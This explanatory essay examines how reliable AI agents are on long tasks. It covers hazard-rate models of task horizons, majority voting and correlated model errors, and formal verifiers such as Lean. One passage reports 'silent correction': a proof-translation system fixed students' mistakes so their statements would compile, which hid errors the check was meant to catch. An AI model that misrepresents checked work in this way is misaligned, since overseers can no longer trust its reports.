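Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve available. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given success so far. If that rate is constant, an agent's success rate decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

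p = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

This is LeCun's formula with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

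Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic one, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the measured 15 minutes. The fit suggested to him that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

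People succeeded more often on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate therefore implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord thought this might be because people are better at correcting failed subtasks. But the human figures also combined people of different abilities, and a group's success rate then declines more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict, even if each person's own hazard rate is constant.

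### Evidence for a falling hazard rate

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to rise or fall, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong. The Weibull curve adds an exponent, k:

p = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original curve. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Ord was convinced by the finding that k was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not find the better fit alone decisive, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

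The values of k for AI models clustered around 0.6 and changed little from one generation to the next. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate per minute falls by about 60% for every tenfold increase in length. Progress came almost entirely from changes in the distribution's other parameter, which lowered the hazard rate by the same factor at every point in a task. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as a model would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. On a task four times as long as that horizon, a constant hazard rate gives a success rate of 6%, k = 0.6 gives 20% and k = 0.37 gives 31%.

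For short tasks, a lower k is bad news. Consider an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's earlier suite could reliably measure:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard rate | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
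| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

For the 99% row, ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 is 0.0145, and multiplying that by 16 hours gives 14 minutes. For the Weibull curve, 0.0145 is first raised to the power 1/0.6, which gives 0.00086, and multiplying that by 16 hours gives 50 seconds.

The choice of curve also affects forecasts. If horizons double every four months and the hazard rate is constant, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon does. With k = 0.6, the delay is nearly three and a half years.

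METR's own curve is a third candidate. Ord reports that it fits slightly better than the Weibull and that the two are similar overall but differ greatly at the extremes. The 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of that under METR's curve. If that ratio held for the 16-hour agent, its 99% horizon would be about 17 minutes of human work under METR's curve, instead of 50 seconds under the Weibull. The data don't show which is right. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them, partly because it would need many more tasks and very short ones.

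Such extrapolation can be very unreliable, as extending the human curve shows. With k = 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 0.6 seconds, which is implausible because reading the instructions takes longer than that. The table's exact limits are therefore less well supported than the general conclusion that a good 50% horizon guarantees little about high reliability.

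The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's first results as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, where older models did about as well. The 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, whereas a Weibull with k = 0.6 predicts about a seventh. Ord had expected such a wide gap to produce a lower k, closer to the human value, and was puzzled that the model's estimated k was close to that of other agents. He noted, though, that the data for any single model are noisy.

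### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

METR's data record whether each run passed but not when it went wrong, so the hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. A falling rate therefore can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. The imaginary model that never errs on half of its tasks completes 57% of them if they have 1,000 steps and 51% if they have 2,000. By those totals, a run that gets through the first 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of getting through the next 1,000. No task became safer along the way, but most of the hard ones had failed by then, leaving mostly easy ones. Ord pointed out in his original paper that each task could have a constant hazard rate even if the average over all tasks appeared to fall.

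There is good evidence that METR's tasks are such a mixture. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, six runs would have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models, with repeated runs of the same model on the same task either all passing or all failing in 83% of cases. Their baseline version of METR's curve, which predicts success from human time and treats runs as independent, implies about 60%.

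Much of the failure near an agent's horizon is therefore systematic. Running GPT-5 again could help with the third of tasks it sometimes solved, but not with the third it never solved. A company that knew which tasks were in the third it solved reliably could assign them to the model with far more confidence than would be justified by its 50% horizon. Task length alone is not enough to identify them.

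This also explains how Hamilton's falling hazard rate can be compatible with the rising error rate Sinha and colleagues observed. They followed models through one uniform task and saw accuracy decline from turn to turn, while METR's curve compares many different tasks. A day-long programming job may include long stretches of routine work and gives the agent time to test what it has done, so it differs from a chain of several hundred one-minute jobs. Only data on when runs fail could show how an agent's risk changes during real work.

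Human time is an especially poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 14-minute horizon in the constant-hazard example falls within this flat range, where a small change in the required success rate could move the horizon by many minutes. A precise 99% horizon in this range would therefore mean little, even with plenty of data.

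### Long tasks in actual research

Most tasks in METR's suite are self-contained and can be graded by software, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

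If the longer tasks take twice as long as the shorter ones on average, a constant hazard rate would imply a 21% success rate on them in October, the square of the 46% rate on the shorter tasks. For March, it would imply 5%. The actual rates were well above both figures, so success fell more slowly with length than LeCun's formula implies, as in METR's data. The mix of tasks may again be responsible, because success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

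These success rates are much lower than METR's chart might suggest. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, extrapolations of the chart greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that an AI can complete. The essay also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. Real research is messier than METR's tasks, so the chart's horizons are a poor guide to how much work to give an AI.

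METR's newer tasks show the limits of automatic grading more directly. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

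## Voting over repeated samples, and the errors it cannot remove

Long tasks need very low error rates at every step. One way to get them from an unreliable model is to run each step several times and take a vote. The mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to show that a computer could work reliably with components that sometimes failed, provided that it carried several copies of each signal and kept restoring the majority value. He assumed that the components failed independently.

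Xuezhi Wang and colleagues applied voting to language models under the name self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times, reasoning afresh each time, and the software returns the most common final answer. Suppose each answer is independently right with probability 0.9 and all wrong answers are the same. A majority of three is then right 97.2% of the time, a majority of five 99.1% and a majority of eleven 99.97%.

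Votes on complete answers don't work for very long tasks, because two answers that each contain thousands of decisions will almost never match.

### A vote at every step

MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues presented in November 2025, votes on each step instead:

1. The software sends the model its instructions and the current state of the task. The model replies with one action and the state that follows from it.
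2. If the reply is too long or in the wrong format, the software discards it. Otherwise the reply counts as one vote.
3. The software keeps drawing replies until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. The winning state goes into the call for the next step.

Every call starts with a short prompt that leaves out the model's earlier reasoning. This avoids the problem Sinha and colleagues found, where a record full of mistakes led to more mistakes. Short steps also make votes likely to match.

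MAKER discards replies that are too long or badly formatted because the researchers found that both faults were signs of confused reasoning. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies of more than about 700 tokens. In one of the longest, the model misread the disks in a puzzle early on and then repeatedly contradicted itself until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Other developers often use software to repair a malformed reply, but MAKER generates a new one, which takes little compute when each reply covers a single step.

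### How large the lead must be

The success rate of this vote has a simple formula if all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Let p be the probability that one vote is right. The right answer wins when it has k + j votes and the wrong one has j, for some number j. A particular sequence of votes that ends this way has probability p^(k+j) × (1 − p)^j. If every right vote in it becomes a wrong one and vice versa, the wrong answer wins, and the probability is (1 − p)^(k+j) × p^j. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever j is. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore also (p/(1 − p))^k to one, and its probability of winning is

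1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising the required lead by one multiplies the odds by 9 if p is 0.9, by 99 if p is 0.99 and by 999 if p is 0.999.

For a task of s steps, the probability of a faultless run is this expression raised to the power s. To reach a target probability t, the lead must be at least

k = ln(s / −ln t) / ln(p / (1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. (This uses an approximation that is very accurate when s is large.) The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

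For a million steps and a 90% chance of overall success, the top of the fraction is ln(1,000,000 / 0.105), or 16.1. Dividing it by ln 9, ln 99 and ln 999 gives 7.3, 3.5 and 2.3:

| Success rate of one vote | Required lead | Average votes per step | Errors after voting | Chance of a faultless million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 1 in 43 million | 97.7% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99.0% |
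| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |

The chances in the last column are above 90% because the lead has to be a whole number. With a lead one vote smaller, they would be 81%, 36% and 37%.

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes about k / (2p − 1) votes. The whole task takes s times as many, and since k grows with ln s, the total number of votes grows with s ln s. A task of a billion steps would need leads of 11, 5 and 4, which means at most about 40% more votes per step than a task of a million steps.

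Voting until one answer has a clear lead is much more efficient than taking a fixed number of votes. If each vote has a 0.9 probability of being correct, voting until one answer leads by eight takes ten votes on average and fails about once in 43 million steps. A majority vote of eleven fails about once in 3,400 steps. The lead rule is more efficient because it stops early when the votes agree and takes more votes when they are split.

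### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested the system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but failed almost every time with more.

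The researchers first tested several models on a random sample of steps. The reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest error rate of the proprietary models, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, had by far the lowest expected cost. It needed a lead of three votes for a 95% chance of success. The software sampled the first vote at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1, and discarded any reply that reached 750 tokens.

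The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The first three votes on each step accounted for nearly all of the cost, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that.

One step needed 18 votes. The model should have moved disk 2 from the third peg to the second, where disk 13 was on top. In the wrong replies, it read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. The counting rule also helped somewhat, because some of the wrong replies put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, which split their votes between two candidates.

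If every step had an error rate of one in a thousand, a step like this would practically never occur, and the first two votes would both be wrong on about one step in a million. Double errors were much more common than that when long and malformed replies counted as votes. Discarding those replies removed many of the double errors but hardly changed the average error rate, because such replies were rare. An earlier trial on 10,000 steps had found no double errors because it was far too small to reveal steps this rare.

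The researchers had also supplied in advance much of what makes real work difficult:

- **The strategy.** Every prompt told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it alone.
- **The division into steps.** Each step was one move of one disk.
- **An exact state.** The positions of the disks and the previous move were all that the model needed to know, and two replies either matched exactly or didn't.

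A short conventional program could solve the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, since they wanted to test whether a model could follow clear instructions a million times. An agent handling a customer's complaint has no such step-by-step instructions, and two good replies will rarely have the same wording.

In a preliminary experiment, the model also divided up the task itself. Some calls proposed ways to split a long multiplication into simpler parts, and others voted on the proposals and the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Each problem had only one correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about tasks with many acceptable answers.

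### Steps where the wrong answer leads

The formula assumes the same p for every step, but p varies in practice. Voting tends to select the model's most common answer to a step, which may be wrong, so it removes the chance errors of Model A but not the systematic errors of Model B. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the success rate from 40% to 23%, and requiring a lead of eight lowers it to 4%.

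Suppose that the model's most likely answer is wrong at one step in 100,000. A million-step task then contains about ten such steps, whatever lead k the vote requires, and raising k makes the wrong answer more likely to win at each of them. The chance that the task contains no such steps is about 1 in 22,000. For that chance to reach 90%, such steps would have to be rarer than about one in 9.5 million.

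Voting can also fail on steps where the right answer is only slightly ahead. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a single step with p = 0.6 spoils 23% of runs even if every other step is perfect. A larger lead does help with these steps, and a lead of eight cuts the figure to 4%. But the hardest steps determine how large the lead k has to be, so a developer who sets k from the average success rate will set it too low.

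### What voting leaves behind in school arithmetic

Kim and colleagues measured how many failures remain after voting. They wrote nine templates for school arithmetic problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They highlight three cases in which a single value accounted for most of a model's failures. One is the juggler problem. In the other two, a single value accounted for 86% of Qwen's failures and 81% of Gemini's.

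These last two have recognisable causes. The Qwen model failed on a problem about a drink made from teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio. When the ratio contained exactly one cup of water, the model tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, which the problem doesn't call for. Gemini failed on a problem about a fruit harvest because it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

More votes helped greatly on some problems and very little on others:

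| Model and problem | Failures per million, 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sugar and water | 2,950 | 741 | 203 |
| Qwen, fruit harvest | 4,400 | 3,500 | 3,080 |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 8,700 | 1,270 | 953 |
| Gemini, popcorn | 55,400 | 33,700 | 25,900 |

On the sugar problem, quadrupling the votes cut Qwen's failures by a factor of almost 15. Failures that share a cause can therefore still be partly chance errors, if the model usually gets those inputs right. On the fruit problem, the same increase cut Qwen's failures by only 30%. Gemini's failures on that problem fell to a seventh when the votes first doubled, and by another quarter when they doubled again.

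The remaining failures were concentrated on fewer and fewer inputs. Kim and colleagues measured this with a number that is 0 when failures are spread evenly over a parameter's possible values and highest when they all fall on one value. In the fruit problem, the maximum is 8/9 for the size of the field, which has nine possible values, and 59/60 for the yield, which has sixty. With 24 votes, Gemini reached the maximum for both, so practically every remaining failure was in a problem that required 35 × 43, a multiplication that only one problem in 540 contains.

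To save computing time, the researchers simulated these votes by drawing from 16 to 40 stored answers per problem. If most of Qwen's 16 answers to a problem happened to be wrong, the problem would look like a permanent failure even though fresh samples might have solved it. The models were also small. A leading model would probably get 35 × 43 right, but it is an open question whether its failures on harder work are as concentrated.

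Average accuracy shows little of this. Even among models with accuracy above 99.9%, failure rates on the same problem differed more than twofold, from 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b to 0.0614% for Qwen. Measuring rates this low by random testing takes many samples, so Kim and colleagues used the concentration of failures to find them faster. They start with random problems, identify which values are common among the failures, and sample those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds, most of the tests use values on which the model is likely to fail.

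The method, known as importance sampling, then weights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. A field size of 35 normally appears in one fruit problem in nine. If the method draws it in eight problems out of nine, each failure found there counts as an eighth of a failure. The software also mixes in some random problems in case the search has missed a weakness. For Gemini on the fruit problem with 16 votes, importance sampling reduced the number of answers needed for a given precision by a factor of 156. Elsewhere the reduction ranged from none to about 17-fold, and it was smallest where failures were common or widely scattered.

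The search also gives developers a list of inputs to fix, either by further training or by adding a safeguard. For example, a calculator would fix a multiplication error that more votes would leave in place.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

If a model keeps repeating its mistakes, a different model might outvote it. Engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which separate teams of programmers write programs from the same specification, a computer runs all of them, and the majority decides. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected when they disagreed.

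*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

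Six of the 27 programs never failed in a million tests, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

The programmers had made the same mistakes separately. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed so far occurred at both universities. People tend to make mistakes in the same parts of a problem because some parts are harder than others.

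Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. The original paper concluded only that voting might bring less reliability than calculations assuming independent failures predict, not that voting was useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three,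 but a smaller circle is enough when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that one program. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, presumably because at least two programs in each had the same mistake.

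Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Single programs passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, and groups of five that voted passed 91% of the time. That improvement was only 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure fell to 24%.

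The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language, and asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made hardly any difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, so voting helps least on the inputs where good programs most need it.

### Panels of different models

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and their errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs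 of accurate models from different companies.

That last finding suggests that better models make worse voting panels, though the evidence is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the difference between the two findings. When the key is wrong, two good models may both give the true answer, and their agreement counts as a shared error. Accurate models also fail mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong answer, so their wrong answers are more likely to match.

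A simple formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If the errors of N voters have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and even a thousand count as only 3.3. The study tried to lower the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards from the answer. This did not improve the results, which fits the small effect of prompts on the programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested. It also casts doubt on a suggestion by Meyerson and colleagues that rewording the prompt could separate correlated errors, although nobody appears to have tried this on steps as small as theirs.

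Real panels lose a similar share of their votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that judged other models' answers were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges of the same quality would have been. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights.

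Adding more models can't make up for this. A proof in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) covers models whose errors all depend partly on one shared influence, such as how misleading a question is. With an unlimited number of models, the error rate of the majority falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

and no further. Here α is the accuracy of each model, ρ is now the strength of the shared influence, from 0 to 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 90% of the time, the error rate can't fall below about 1% when ρ is 0.3, or about 3.5% when it is 0.5. Independent voters of the same accuracy could reach any error rate at all.

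Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective votes, the three were worth about 1.2 independent votes. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation arises because everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong when it happens, but this applies to people as well.

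A developer can improve a panel by choosing models that differ from one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two models share patterns of writing if their texts take up much less space compressed together than separately. On ten unrelated benchmarks, agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When similarity was measured by the meaning of the texts instead, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.141 and 0.139.

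Choosing models this way would roughly halve the excess agreement, but the least similar pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce. The relationship was also fairly weak, with a correlation of about −0.2 after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It is useful for choosing among many candidates, but it can't guarantee that two particular models will fail separately.

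A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model taking part. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, so the weaker models often outvoted the stronger ones. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a better way of choosing among their answers than counting votes could have raised the panel's score far above 84.3%.

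## Checking answers and declining to answer

When 15 models answered questions about Colombian law, at least one almost always had the right answer, but a majority vote sometimes chose a wrong one. A verifier instead checks each answer and accepts or rejects it. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer and the system releases only accepted answers, every released answer is right, no matter how often the model is wrong.

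### Verifiers that never accept a wrong answer

Logicians call such a verifier sound. The clearest example is the kernel of a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the kernel of the proof assistant Lean as a small piece of code that uses basic logical axioms to check a proof for gaps. A wrong proof has at least one gap, so the kernel rejects it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

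Random sampling then makes the system slower but does not make its output less correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the system needs 1/p attempts on average. At p = 0.01 that is 100 attempts, and 459 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. A sound verifier may reject some right answers, but this only means more attempts unless it rejects every right answer to a question. Some proposed theorems are false and the model cannot prove others, so the system needs a limit on attempts, after which it reports that it has found no proof.

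On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof a day later. The main search had taken about six weeks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three.

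Kernels are software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean display a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. This is why the Lean community ran Alpöge's proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. These checkers may not be fully independent, because Knight and Leveson's experiment found that separate programmers tend to make the same mistakes. But con-leche and a third checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

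### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. The risk of a mismatch was small for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had already written the formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes their work on it for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one stated in Mathlib, and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it didn't assume the hypothesis.

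In an earlier case, in November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a valid Lean proof for problem 124 on a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the mathematician Terence Tao points out in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Aristotle had solved this weaker version. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun by asking someone to confirm that the statement was correct.

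Translating a problem into Lean can introduce further errors. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. A faithful Lean version must add that the set isn't empty. Without that condition the statement is false, so no amount of sampling will produce a proof. Another version swaps "there is" and "for every", so it requires only that for each point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true because x can be y. A model could prove it at once, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

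Such errors are common. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. One system, an agent that could use Lean while it worked, wrote statements that compiled 87.2% of the time, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Access to Lean's error messages explained most of the agent's improvement at writing statements that compile, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of statements the judges rejected.

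The translation can also hide mistakes that a check should catch. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts found that it had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 wrong ones (about 19%). In twelve cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the system fixed it because the statement would not otherwise compile in Lean. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction".

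One remedy is to settle the statement before the search for a proof begins. For a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, the research group Epoch AI took 50 statements from a public library and translated the other 18 by machine, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed each translation. A model must prove or disprove exactly the approved statement. This still leaves room for judgement because, according to Quanta Magazine, Erdős's wording was sometimes ambiguous and Bloom had to choose the most sensible reading.

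Verified software has the same weakness. In early 2026, the Lean developer Kim Morrison used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write a version of the compression library zlib in Lean. This took about 660 sessions over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gibibyte returns the original data, which no test suite could establish. But a program that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, which doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. According to slides from Lean (2026), the program also passed zlib's test suite, so ordinary testing covered some of what the theorem left out.

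The proof also covered only part of what runs on the computer. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing with automatically generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on. The 105 million test runs revealed only one other bug, in a part of the library that had no proof, and no memory errors in the program's own code.

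### Proofs about a model and proofs about its output

Language models are random, enormous and sensitive to small changes in a prompt. People sometimes object that formal verification therefore can't apply to them, and this is a good argument against trying to prove that a model always answers correctly. Such a proof would have to cover every possible prompt and would need a formal definition of a right answer to each one.

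Proving something about one output is a much smaller job, because the output is fixed text by the time the kernel reads it. Sutherland could check Alpöge's proof without knowing Claude's parameters, its temperature setting or the load on Anthropic's servers.

This approach is limited because it requires a formal definition of success. A programmer can write one for a sorting program, but nobody has one for a fair reply to a complaint. Partial checks are still possible. For example, a shop could verify that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid, even though it couldn't prove that the customer deserved the refund.

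### Verifiers that make mistakes

Most practical verifiers, such as test suites and model judges, accept some wrong answers. Suppose that a model is right with probability p, and that the verifier accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then gives an accepted right answer with probability pa and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. The error rate among accepted answers is therefore

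(1 − p)f / (pa + (1 − p)f)

For a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the results are:

| Success rate of one attempt | Average attempts per accepted answer | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.05% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.55% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 31% |
| 1% | 17 | 83% |

The verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/f, which is 20 here. Odds of 9:1 become 180:1, but odds of 1:9 become only 20:9. Raising a model's accuracy from 90% to 99.999% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 99,999:1, so the verifier can accept at most about one in 11,000 of the wrong answers.

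Sampling until the verifier accepts an answer doesn't lower the error rate on a given task, because the first accepted answer is as likely to be wrong as any other accepted answer. On a mixture of tasks, it can raise the overall error rate. Suppose each attempt has a 0.99 probability of being correct on half the tasks and 0.1 on the other half. With one attempt per task, 4% of accepted answers are wrong. If the system keeps trying until it has an accepted answer for every task, 15.5% are wrong, because the hard tasks then contribute as many accepted answers as the easy ones.

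Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated the problem by taking solutions that had passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and running them through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' solutions failed the hidden tests more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The researchers then awarded one point for each correct solution and deducted up to eight for each wrong one that passed the original tests. Under this scoring, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing were free, and for some weak models it was zero.

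Test suites still miss some errors. The worst program in the experiment by Ron and colleagues failed on about 1% of inputs. A program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing the 200 random tests used as the entry check.
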